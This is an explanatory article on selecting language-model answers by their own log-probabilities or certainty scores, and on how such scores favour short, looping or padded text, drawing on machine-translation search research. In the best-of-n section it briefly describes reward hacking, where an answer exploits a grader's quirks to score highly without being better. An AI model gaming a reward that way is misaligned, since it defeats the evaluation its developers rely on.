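# Selecting language model answers by likelihood or self-certainty, and the bias toward short, repetitive or degenerate text

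## How a model's own probabilities can score its answers

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so a system that collects several answers needs a way to choose one. One way that takes little extra computation is to reuse the probabilities the model computed while writing. The system can choose the answer that was most probable under the model, or the one for which the model's probabilities were most concentrated on a few next words. This requires no human ratings, answer key or second model.

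The text with the highest probability under a language model is often short, generic or repetitive, so a rule that looks for high probability can pick such text over a good answer. This problem is old, and researchers first tried to fix it by correcting for length. More recently they have turned to scores that measure how peaked the model's probabilities are and ignore which word it wrote. Whether these scores avoid the problem or replace one preference about length and style with another depends a good deal on their formulas.

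### Tokens, distributions and best-of-n

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, the model first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains a hundred thousand or more. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the answer. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same prompt soon diverge.

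The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. The product of hundreds of such probabilities becomes too small to handle, so people add their logarithms instead. In this example, the log-probabilities −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11 sum to −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

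Best-of-n means sampling n answers to one prompt, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. The rule that picks the answer is called the selector. It is usually a reward model, a separate model that developers train, mostly on human preferences, to grade answers.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, set out the case for doing without one. A good reward model often needs as many parameters as the model whose answers it grades, so training and running it is expensive. It also tends to become unreliable on text unlike its training data. And it has errors that an optimizer can exploit: an answer can earn a high reward through some quirk of the grader without being any better, which is known as reward hacking. Averaging several reward models helps only in part and costs more still. The next-token distributions,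 by contrast, are already there once the model has written its answer. (Whether scores built from them are any harder to exploit is a separate matter, and the cost argument doesn't settle it.)

Majority voting is another way to select an answer without a reward model. A program extracts the final answer from each sample, counts how many samples gave each answer, and returns the most common one. This works well when answers are short and easy to compare, as in a math problem that ends in a number. It doesn't work well for free text, because sixty-four samples of an essay or a computer program will usually be sixty-four different strings with one vote each, and voting is then no better than picking a sample at random. Even on math problems, voting gives the same weight to a sound derivation and a flawed one that happens to end in the same number.

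One workaround, universal self-consistency, is to give the model all its samples and ask which is most consistent with the rest. As Kang and colleagues point out, the samples must fit in the model's input, and in earlier tests on grade-school math, accuracy fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. Scoring each answer separately avoids both problems, which is much of its appeal for open-ended tasks.

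Some methods combine scores with voting. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights each sample's vote by its score, sometimes after discarding the low-scoring samples. Kang and colleagues rank the N samples by score and give the sample at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. With p = 0 this is plain majority voting, and as p grows it approaches best-of-n. A good result from a weighted vote is therefore weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because most of the improvement may come from the voting.

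### The scores

All the scores below are confidence scores, which use only the model's own next-token probabilities. Likelihood scores depend on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, while certainty scores depend on the shape of the distribution at each position, regardless of which token the model wrote.

In the formulas, pᵢ(j) is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i, yᵢ is the answer's token at that position, V is the vocabulary size, and logarithms are natural. Here n is the answer's length in tokens, not the number of sampled answers as in best-of-n.

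| Score | Formula for a whole answer | Probabilities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) | Written tokens |
| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) | Written tokens |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | exp(−mean log-probability) | Written tokens |
| Negative entropy | (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j) | Full distribution; the top tokens often come close |
| Self-certainty | −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V·pᵢ(j)) | Full distribution |
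| Top-k token confidence | Cᵢ = −(1/k) × the sum of log pᵢ(j) over the k most probable tokens, averaged over all positions | Top k tokens |
| Lowest group confidence | The lowest average of Cᵢ in any sliding window of 2,048 tokens | Top k tokens |

The summed log-probability is the logarithm of the answer's probability. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, the simplest form of length normalization; other forms divide by some function of the length. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability. In the three-token example, the mean is −0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. Because perplexity falls as the mean log-probability rises, picking the lowest perplexity always selects the same answer as picking the highest mean log-probability, and results reported for one method apply to the other.

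Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when the distribution is uniform, with all tokens equally likely, so its negative can serve as a certainty score. Kang and colleagues introduced self-certainty, which is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the next-token distributions from the uniform distribution. KL divergence measures the distance between two distributions as an average of their log-ratio. Kang and colleagues chose it over entropy and some other candidates because it selected answers better in their tests with many samples.

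Fu and colleagues use a related score computed over only the k most probable tokens. Its formula has a minus sign, so the score rises as the log-probabilities fall. A high score still indicates confidence because most of the k tokens are runners-up, which have very little probability when the top token takes nearly all of it. Fu and colleagues also call the average of this score over an answer "self-certainty", as do Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, with k set to 20. Here, "self-certainty" refers only to the full-vocabulary score, which is a different quantity.

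Top-k confidence, unlike self-certainty, doesn't measure how far a distribution is from uniform. Self-certainty is zero for a uniform distribution and positive for every other. Top-k confidence is lowest when exactly k tokens share the probability evenly, and it is higher for distributions flatter than that. If 100,000 tokens are all equally likely, the model is about as uncertain as it can be, but its top-20 confidence is 11.5, compared with a minimum of 3.0. Real distributions are rarely so flat, so this may seldom matter in practice.

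When token confidence is averaged over a long answer, thousands of confident tokens can hide one stretch where the reasoning goes wrong. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues use lowest group confidence, which averages token confidence within a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and scores the whole answer by its lowest window. This score can also be used to stop an answer early, because once a window falls below a threshold, nothing written later can raise the minimum.

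The experiments include a few variants. Fu and colleagues also average the lowest tenth of the windows (bottom-10% group confidence) or only the last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence). Zhou and colleagues test the maximum log-probability, which is the log-probability of the top token, whether or not the model wrote that token. They also test the logit gap, which is the difference in log-probability between the top token and a lower-ranked one, the twentieth in their main comparison. Kang and colleagues' candidates included the sum of the squared probabilities, a measure of concentration related to Gini impurity.

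### Two distributions on which the scores disagree

Certainty scores do not all measure the same thing, as an example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows. Under distribution A, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the model is nearly sure to write the first token, while under distribution B, (0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001), it is about equally likely to write either of the first two.

A has an entropy of 0.17 and B has an entropy of 0.71, so A is much more certain by that measure. But B is more certain by self-certainty, which is 2.08 for A and 2.42 for B.

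The reversal comes from the weights. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, so tokens that the model will almost never write hardly count. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, 1/V. In B each of the two tokens at 0.001 adds 1.38 to the score, while the two plausible tokens together take away 0.35. In A the three tokens at 0.01 add only 0.80 each. The tokens nobody will ever see decide the result. (In mathematical terms, the two scores are the two directions of the same KL divergence, apart from a constant: self-certainty averages over the uniform distribution, negative entropy over the model's own.)

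With a real vocabulary the imbalance is far greater. Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens, and all those outside the top 100 share a thousandth of the probability. If we halve the probability of each of these unlikely tokens and give the difference to the top 100, the text will barely change, since the shift affects about one draw in 2,000. Entropy falls by about 0.01, but self-certainty rises by about 0.69, twice the gap between A and B. The name "self-certainty" is therefore misleading, because the formula doesn't compute how sure the model is of its next word. Self-certainty could still be a good selector, since the far tail of the distribution may well carry information about whether the model has a sound basis for its answer.

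Truncation can also change the ranking. With k = 2, top-k confidence is 2.32 for A and 0.70 for B, so A ranks higher, as it does with entropy. At k = 3, A still leads by 3.08 to 2.77. B overtakes A only at k = 4, where the score covers the whole vocabulary and differs from self-certainty by a constant. So a result for the top-20 score may not hold for self-certainty, or vice versa.

### What it means for a score to choose badly

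A score has a length bias if, among answers of the same quality, it tends to be higher for longer ones or for shorter ones. This bias is hard to measure because length and quality are related. Hard questions draw longer answers and more mistakes, so even a score that tracks correctness perfectly will correlate with length across a set of questions. Evidence of bias therefore has to come from comparing answers of the same quality, or at least answers to the same question. Style bias is defined the same way for how an answer is written, for instance when a score rises because the answer uses headings or stock phrases.

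Degenerate text is output that is empty, cut short, looping or without content. It is easy to recognize as bad, but best-of-n selection may favor it. Suppose one sample in a hundred is a loop and the score ranks loops above everything else. With 4 samples per question, the selector returns a loop on about 4% of questions. With 64 samples, it does so on about 47%. A flaw that is rare in single answers can therefore ruin selection from a large pool.

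Researchers often measure how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the score is used to select answers, the comparison must stay within one question, because best-of-n only chooses among answers to the same question. If two correct answers to a question score 5 and 2, and two incorrect ones score 3 and 1, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the within-question AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC for a whole test is the average over questions that have both correct and incorrect answers.

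Zhou and colleagues use a small example to show that pooling answers from different questions can make a score look better at selecting answers than it is. A model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. On the hard question, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help choose between answers. The example is extreme, but in their own data about 99% of the pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer came from different questions, so a pooled AUROC is almost no guide to how well a score selects among answers to the same question.

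Voting accuracy can also understate how well a score ranks answers. In another of the paper's examples, four of five samples give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the correct sample scores 2. The score ranks the correct sample above all the wrong ones, so best-of-n would return the correct answer, but a score-weighted vote picks the wrong one, 4 to 2.

Within-question AUROC can be high even when best-of-n selects degenerate text, because AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, while best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a question has ten correct and ten incorrect answers. Nine of the incorrect answers score below every correct one, but the tenth, a repetitive loop, scores above them all. The AUROC is 0.9, yet best-of-n selects the loop. Ideally, an experiment reports both the AUROC and the accuracy of the selected answers.

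### Who can compute these scores

The likelihood scores need one number per token. Top-k and lowest group confidence need the k largest probabilities at each position. Negative entropy is defined over the whole distribution, but the top 20 tokens often give a fair approximation because the rest contribute little. Self-certainty can't be approximated this way because it depends mostly on the tokens outside the top 20.

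In late 2026 the main commercial providers expose little of this for their newest models. OpenAI's API can return the log-probability of each written token and a list of up to 20 of the most probable alternatives (OpenAI, *Create a model response*). But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so developers can't get log-probabilities from them. Log-probabilities are available from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only when the model answers without reasoning first.

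Google has also restricted access to token log-probabilities in its newer Gemini models. For older models, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens and of 1 to 20 alternatives per step. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked why this had stopped working and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported losing them on 2.5 as well.

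Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that response field empty. It also returns only one answer per request, but this is a minor obstacle because a developer can repeat the request to get more answers.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. vLLM, a widely used program for running them, returns up to 20 log-probabilities per token by default. Users can raise the limit to the whole vocabulary, but running time grows almost in proportion to the number requested, according to an answer in the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* Retrieving the values is the slow part, and self-certainty doesn't require retrieving them all. Models compute a raw score, or logit, for each token before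 turning these scores into probabilities. Self-certainty at one position equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, minus their mean, minus log V. Code that runs next to the model can compute this and return a single number per token. Outside users of closed models can't run such code, and they get at most 20 alternatives per position, which is too few to compute self-certainty.

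## What the arithmetic of each score rewards

Some of the scores' biases regarding length and repetition follow from their formulas alone. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question that requires some reasoning. The first is a refusal of 4 tokens, each with probability 0.5. The second is a correct answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95. The third also has 200 tokens, but it falls into a loop. Its first 20 tokens each have probability 0.9, and the other 180 each have probability 0.999, because a phrase that has already repeated several times is easy to predict. Token probabilities vary far more in real answers, but round values keep the arithmetic simple.

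### Three answers under five scores

Translation systems ran into the length problem early. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, list three corrections that were common at the time. The simplest is the mean log-probability. A word reward adds a constant, γ, for every token. The formula in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) divides the sum by a penalty that grows more slowly than the length itself, and an exponent α controls how slowly. Google's engineers had first tried dividing by the length, then by the length to the power α, for which values of 0.6 to 0.7 usually worked best. (Their final score also has a term that favors translations covering the whole source sentence, which has no counterpart here.)

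In the table, S is the answer's summed log-probability and m is its length in tokens; n is the number of samples.

| Score | Formula | Refusal | Correct answer | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | S | −2.77 | −10.26 | −2.29 |
| Google's length penalty, α = 0.6 | S / ((5 + m)/6)^α | −2.17 | −1.23 | −0.27 |
| Word reward, γ = 0.05 | S + γm | −2.57 | −0.26 | +7.71 |
| Mean log-probability | S / m | −0.69 | −0.051 | −0.011 |
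| Self-certainty, with an even tail | See below | 0.69 | 3.00 | 6.45 |

The summed log-probability ranks the correct answer last. Every token adds a number that is zero or negative, so the sum can never rise as an answer gets longer. Each token of the correct answer is nearly twice as probable as each token of the refusal, but the correct answer has 200 tokens, so the refusal as a whole is about 1,800 times as probable.

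Murray and Chiang describe the same effect as a budget. The empty answer's score is the probability the model gives to stopping immediately. To beat it, any other answer has to keep its score above that level for its whole length. In their example, a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold, the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by the third step. If the model overestimates the probability of stopping early, its later predictions can't correct the mistake, because an answer that has ended has no later tokens.

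All three corrections rank the correct answer above the refusal if they are strong enough. In this example, Google's exponent has to be above about 0.42 and the word reward above about 0.038. Google used an exponent of 0.2 in most of its experiments, which would still leave the refusal ahead, with a score of −2.56 against −5.06 for the correct answer. The right strength also varies from task to task. Murray and Chiang's tuned word rewards ranged from 0.35 to 1.20, depending on the language pair and the search settings.

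Values like those would be far too high here. With a reward of γ per token, a token raises the rewarded score whenever its probability is above e^−γ. This threshold is 0.951 for a reward of 0.05 and 0.70 for a reward of 0.35. If most of a model's tokens have probabilities above the threshold, the score rises with length.

None of the length corrections helps against the loop. Each one ranks two answers of equal length in the same order as their summed log-probabilities, so it can't detect repetition. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) make the same point in *MAP's not dead yet* about a translation system that sometimes copies its input. The copy is about as long as a real translation, so normalizing by length doesn't solve the problem.

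Length normalization can even rank first a loop that the plain sum would reject. For example, a loop might be harder to enter, with 20 opening tokens at probability 0.5, but then run for 400 tokens at 0.999. Its sum is −14.26, lower than that of any answer in the table. Its mean is −0.034, which beats the correct answer's −0.051, and it also wins under Google's formula, with −1.11 against −1.23. The longer such a loop runs, the more its high-probability tokens dilute the low-probability opening.

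Padding has the same effect, because averaging removes the penalty on length but still rewards predictable text. A wrong answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.94, has a mean log-probability of −0.062 and scores below the correct answer. Adding 100 tokens of stock phrases, each with probability 0.999, raises its mean to −0.042, which is above the correct answer's score.

The certainty scores depend on the whole distribution, so the token probabilities above aren't enough to compute them. If the written token is always the most probable one and the remaining probability is spread evenly across a large vocabulary, self-certainty at one position is very nearly −log(1 − p), where p is the top token's probability. Averaging this over positions gives the last row of the table. The loop again scores highest, and negative entropy gives the same order.

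The mean log-probability depends mostly on the surprising tokens in an answer, while self-certainty depends mostly on the ones that were almost certain. If a token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, its log-probability rises by only 0.01, but self-certainty rises by 4.6 under the same assumption of an even tail. Repeated phrases, copied text and boilerplate are full of almost certain tokens, which is a reason to expect self-certainty to favor them. Real tails aren't even, so this calculation doesn't show how large the bias is. A plain average doesn't depend on length itself, but lowest group confidence does, because a longer answer has more windows in which the score can drop.

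### Why the most probable text is untypical

The refusal also has an advantage over the correct answer because there are few ways to write it, and a likelihood score compares single wordings without adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word an answer. This exact refusal has a probability of 6%, while this exact correct answer has a probability of 0.0035%. But a 200-token answer can be worded in many ways, and if 10,000 of them were as probable as this one, the model would give one of them 35% of the time.

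*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but its probability is only about 7 × 10⁻²³, so it will almost certainly never occur. The combined probability is 8% for the roughly 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and about 97% for all sequences with 50 to 70 heads.

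In information theory, the sequences one does see are called typical. The typical set contains every sequence whose average negative log-probability per flip is within some small distance ε of the entropy of a single flip, which is 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). As sequences get longer, the set's total probability approaches 1, however small ε is. A sequence with 60 heads in 100 flips averages exactly 0.673. The sequence of 100 heads averages 0.511, about eight standard deviations below the expected value, so the mode lies well outside the typical set.

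The written equivalent of 100 heads would be an answer with almost no surprising words. Ordinary prose uses surprising words all the time. Each one is unlikely where it appears, but a long text would very rarely have none.

### How much information readers expect

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turn this into a claim about readers. They measure a text's information content by its negative log-probability, so less probable text carries more information. If people use language to communicate efficiently without overloading the listener, they should find text with too little information dull and text with too much hard to follow. Text that seems human should then have an information content close to the model's entropy, which is the average information content of its samples. Meister and colleagues call this the expected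 information hypothesis.

The test used stories and news summaries from two older models, GPT-2 and BART, each run with several methods of choosing words. Human raters scored the texts, and the entropy for each prompt was estimated from 100 samples. Stories whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy got higher ratings on average than other stories. Most of the worst-rated stories had much less information than a normal sample, even after dividing by length.

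This is decent evidence that text can be too predictable, but weak evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that text can be too unpredictable. As Meister and colleagues acknowledge, fewer than 5% of the rated texts had more information than the interval allows, because nearly all the methods favored probable words. The comparison also counts human-written texts among the good ones. Training fits a model's probabilities to human text, so under a well-fitted model the information in such text would be close to the entropy, whatever readers expect.

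The theorem about typical sets also applies to language models only by analogy. It holds for processes that are stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that the rules don't change with position and that one long run shows everything the process can do. A model that can stop for good at an end token is not ergodic.

Typical text isn't always good either. Drawing tokens at random from the model yields typical text almost by definition, and Meister and colleagues note in *Locally Typical Sampling* that this method isn't known for its quality. Yoshida and colleagues show why with the example of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical story has ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than to be misspelled in any particular way, so the most probable individual stories are the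 ones without mistakes, and a higher likelihood means better text in this example.

One explanation of bad modes requires only a little repetitive noise in the training data. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, and a fraction of the training examples instead contain one of 10 equally likely bad outputs. Each good translation is more likely than any bad output as long as that fraction is below one third. But if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts and the same 10 bad outputs, the fraction must be below 8 × 10⁻³⁰ to keep a bad output from becoming the mode. No real dataset is that clean, so a model that learned the data perfectly would have a bad mode, even though a person who sampled from it might never see a bad abstract.

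Eikema (2024) argues in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* that both accounts are incomplete. He challenges the noise account with an earlier finding that translation models can assign the empty output a higher probability than the correct one even when no training example is empty. He also questions whether bad modes are inherent in good models of language, since grammar-correction systems have modes that are fine. He suggests that models spread their probability too widely because they have to treat different contexts as similar to handle new ones. No experiment has yet tested this hypothesis.

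The grammar example fits the arithmetic because a sentence with a mistake usually has only one or two good corrections, so each can have a high probability. An essay question has very many good answers, so each has almost no probability. Selection by summed likelihood should therefore be safer when few answers are acceptable. A math problem is somewhere in between, since its final answer is unique but can be derived in different ways.

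Reasoning may also differ from prose in how information is distributed. A theory in psycholinguistics holds that people spread information evenly over what they say. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, measured the average entropy of each reasoning step in solutions by the model Qwen3-8B. Choosing the solution whose steps varied most in entropy gave 72.2% accuracy on the AIME 2025 math competition, against 64.4% for the solution whose steps varied least. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap is a little over two problems. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the accuracies were 45.6% and 43.3%. The evidence is thin, but it doesn't suggest that evenly spread information is a sign of correct reasoning.

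### What sampling allows a score to find

Best-of-n can return only what the model has sampled, so a bad mode does harm only if it is among the samples. An output of probability p appears at least once among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The empty translation in the rowing example has a probability of about 0.00004, so it would appear among 64 samples only 0.26% of the time, compared with 47% for the one-in-a-hundred loop in the earlier example.

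Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) work out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how many samples it takes to find a model's most likely output. Drawing log(1/ρ)/p samples is enough to find an output of probability p with a failure rate of at most ρ. For a 95% chance of success, about 300 samples are enough when p is 0.01, and about 75,000 when p is 0.00004. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that can only draw samples and look up their likelihoods avoids this dependence on 1/p.

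A set of 64 samples will therefore rarely include the exact mode of a long answer, and a search that finds the mode can make likelihood look more dangerous than it is in best-of-n. The harm in best-of-n depends on the total probability of all the bad outputs that score well. A model may produce thousands of different loops, each as rare as the empty translation. If they add up to 1% of its answers, they do as much harm as a single loop with a probability of 1%.

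The coin and the misspelled stories have no such class of outliers. The most probable of 64 coin sequences will usually have about 71 heads, which is unusual but far from 100. If all spelling mistakes are equally likely, the most probable of 64 stories will usually have about four mistakes instead of ten. Moderate selection can capture much of the benefit of high likelihood while staying far from the mode.

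With more samples, the selected answer gets closer to the one with the highest possible score. In some of their tests with real models, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall as the number of samples grew. One reason was that selecting by summed log-probability favored short answers that skipped the reasoning, as expected from the arithmetic.

There is also a general limit on how far best-of-n can move a model's output. Researchers often measure this shift as the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary samples, and for years many of them calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper bound, not the exact value. At n = 64 the bound is 3.17 nats, about the divergence from restricting the model to a fixed 4% of its ordinary output.

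The bound is nearly exact when every answer is improbable, as with long free text. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. The bound is loose when a few answers have most of the probability. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how many samples one draws.

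The bound grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Because it holds for any score, it limits how far selection can shift the output but not in which direction. Even a small divergence can be harmful if the shift is toward loops, because raising their share from 1% to 47% accounts for only about 1.5 nats.

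## Exact search in translation models and the bias toward short output

Samples rarely include a model's mode, so finding out what it looks like requires a search. Machine translation researchers did this first because they wanted their systems to output the most probable translation. They usually used beam search, which writes translations one token at a time and keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step. A wider beam (a larger k) considers more candidates, so it usually finds a more probable translation. Narrow beams are still common in translation, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026).

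Murray and Chiang found that widening the beam can make translations much worse, which suggests that probability does not reliably track quality. When they widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations from 0 to 100, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. The outputs shrank from 90% of the reference length to 31%, and 37.3% of them were empty. The narrow beam had worked better because it missed the outputs with the highest model scores. In their rowing example, the stop token, which ends the text, ranked only 622nd among the possible first tokens. A beam of 10 therefore discards the empty translation at once, while a beam of 1,000 keeps it, and it ends up scoring higher than the real translations.

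### Finding the true mode

Even a beam of 1,000 can miss the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that always finds it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible translations of 20 tokens, too many to check one by one. But adding tokens can never raise the summed log-probability, so once a partial translation scores below a complete one already found, the search can discard every translation that begins that way.

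The search starts with the score of an ordinary beam search result as its threshold. It then works depth-first, extending one partial translation as far as it can before trying another. It drops a branch as soon as the score falls below the threshold, and it raises the threshold whenever it completes a higher-scoring translation. At each position it tries the stop token first, which often raises the threshold early. In the rowing example, the empty translation would raise the threshold so far that the search would soon drop the correct one. When no branches are left, the highest-scoring complete translation is certain to be the mode.

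Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 English–German test sentences with a standard translation model of the time. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always empty for sentences longer than 40 tokens. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, while beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search had missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With two other architectures, the most probable translation was empty for 41% and 48% of the sentences. With a larger, highly tuned model, it was still empty for 25.8%.

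The empty translation was the extreme case of a general bias toward short output, so forbidding it didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence, the most probable translation was often only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

### What length corrections achieved

The table shows BLEU with and without the corrections described earlier. The English–German rows cover only 48.3% of the test set. Exact search takes much longer when it accounts for length, and Stahlberg and Byrne gave up on any sentence that took more than a day. The sentences they kept were easier, so the scores are higher than on the full set.

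| System and search | Summed log-probability | Mean log-probability | Tuned word reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English, beam 10 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| Russian–English, beam 1,000 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| French–English, beam 10 | 30.0 | 30.7 | 29.4 |
| French–English, beam 200 | 19.4 | 30.7 | 29.8 |
| English–German subset, beam 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 | not tested |
| English–German subset, exact search | 27.2 | 36.4 | not tested |

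Both corrections repaired nearly all the damage from wide beams, though the word reward needed retuning for each beam width. In English-to-French translation, outputs at a beam width of 10 were already slightly longer than the references, and both corrections lowered BLEU a little.

Dividing by length means a score can rise as the output grows, so Stahlberg and Byrne kept a separate score to beat for each possible length. Exact search with the mean log-probability still scored 36.4, below the 37.0 of unnormalized beam search with a beam of 10, and they concluded that length normalization doesn't fix the underlying fault in the model. Normalized beam search, the more useful comparison for choosing a selector, scored 36.3, so maximizing the mean log-probability exactly did no worse than maximizing it approximately. But the search covered only a limited range of lengths, for example up to 1.2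 times the source, so it was unlikely to find the long loops that this score can favor.

Exact search scored highest, with a BLEU of 37.9, when Stahlberg and Byrne gave it the length of the reference translation. A real system wouldn't have that information, but the result suggests that likelihood is a decent guide to quality among translations of the right length.

### Why stopping gets too much probability

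Murray and Chiang trace the problem to label bias. A model that writes token by token must divide the probability of each prefix among its continuations, and it can't lower that total later if the prefix turns out to be a poor start. In their toy example, a model translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word. Suppose that, after reading only *un*, it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. Three words can follow "a" (helicopter, chopper and whirlybird), so each of those translations might get 0.2. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so "an autogyro" gets the full 0.4 and becomes the most probable translation. The stop token is the extreme case, since a finished text keeps all its probability instead of dividing it among continuations.

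Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object that label bias, strictly speaking, arises when a model has to make decisions before it has read all of its input. A translation model reads the whole source sentence before it writes anything. Murray and Chiang acknowledge this difference but point out that such a model can still misestimate the probability of a prefix. Their account explains why overestimating the probability of the stop token does lasting damage, but not why models overestimate it.

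Label smoothing is one cause of the bias toward short output. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct token toward 1. With label smoothing, developers typically set the target at about 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary, to keep the model from becoming overconfident. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, calculated the effect on a perfectly trained model. Every token lowers a translation's log-probability by at least about 0.105 nats, even when only one token could be correct. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the stop token always gets a probability of at least 0.1/32,000, even at the first position. As a result, any translation of more than 120 tokens scores below the empty translation, whatever the source text is.

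Liang and colleagues then tried to undo the effect by subtracting a small amount from every token's probability and rescaling the rest. At a beam width of 200, this raised English–German BLEU from 37.2 to 39.3. But the best result required subtracting 1,000 times the theoretical amount, so the correction must also have offset other errors. A model trained without smoothing still lost about two BLEU points when the beam widened from 4 to 200.

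Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, found that using the same stop token for sentences of every length was a larger cause of empty output than label smoothing. With a beam of 512, their German–English system produced empty output for 52.5% of 200 test sentences, and removing label smoothing lowered this only to 43%. The training data contained no empty translations, but because the same token ended every sentence, the model gave it some probability even at the first position. When they used a different stop token for each output length, the share of empty outputs fell to 2.5%. The translations were still only 74% as long as the references, so a bias toward short output remained.

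Another remedy is to let the model give some tokens zero probability, which standard models never do. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, replaced the function that computes token probabilities with one that can return exactly zero. In standard models without label smoothing, the empty string was more probable than the beam search result for 4% to 23% of sentences, depending on the language pair. The usual amount of label smoothing raised this share to between 22% and 54%. In the new models without label smoothing, it was below 1% for all six pairs.

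The number of acceptable answers also matters. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained models of the same architecture for translation and for grammar correction, all without label smoothing. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. In grammar correction, beams wider than 10 always found the most likely output, and quality leveled off instead of falling. This supports the earlier calculation that likelihood is safer when the probability is split among only a few good answers.

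### Exact search in general language models

Yoshida and colleagues used the same search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. LLaMA's mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's for 16% and Guanaco's for 7.7%. Fine-tuning on complete responses evidently helped, but it left other bad modes. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty modes came mostly from factual questions with a single answer, while the fine-tuned models' empty modes came mainly from open-ended requests.

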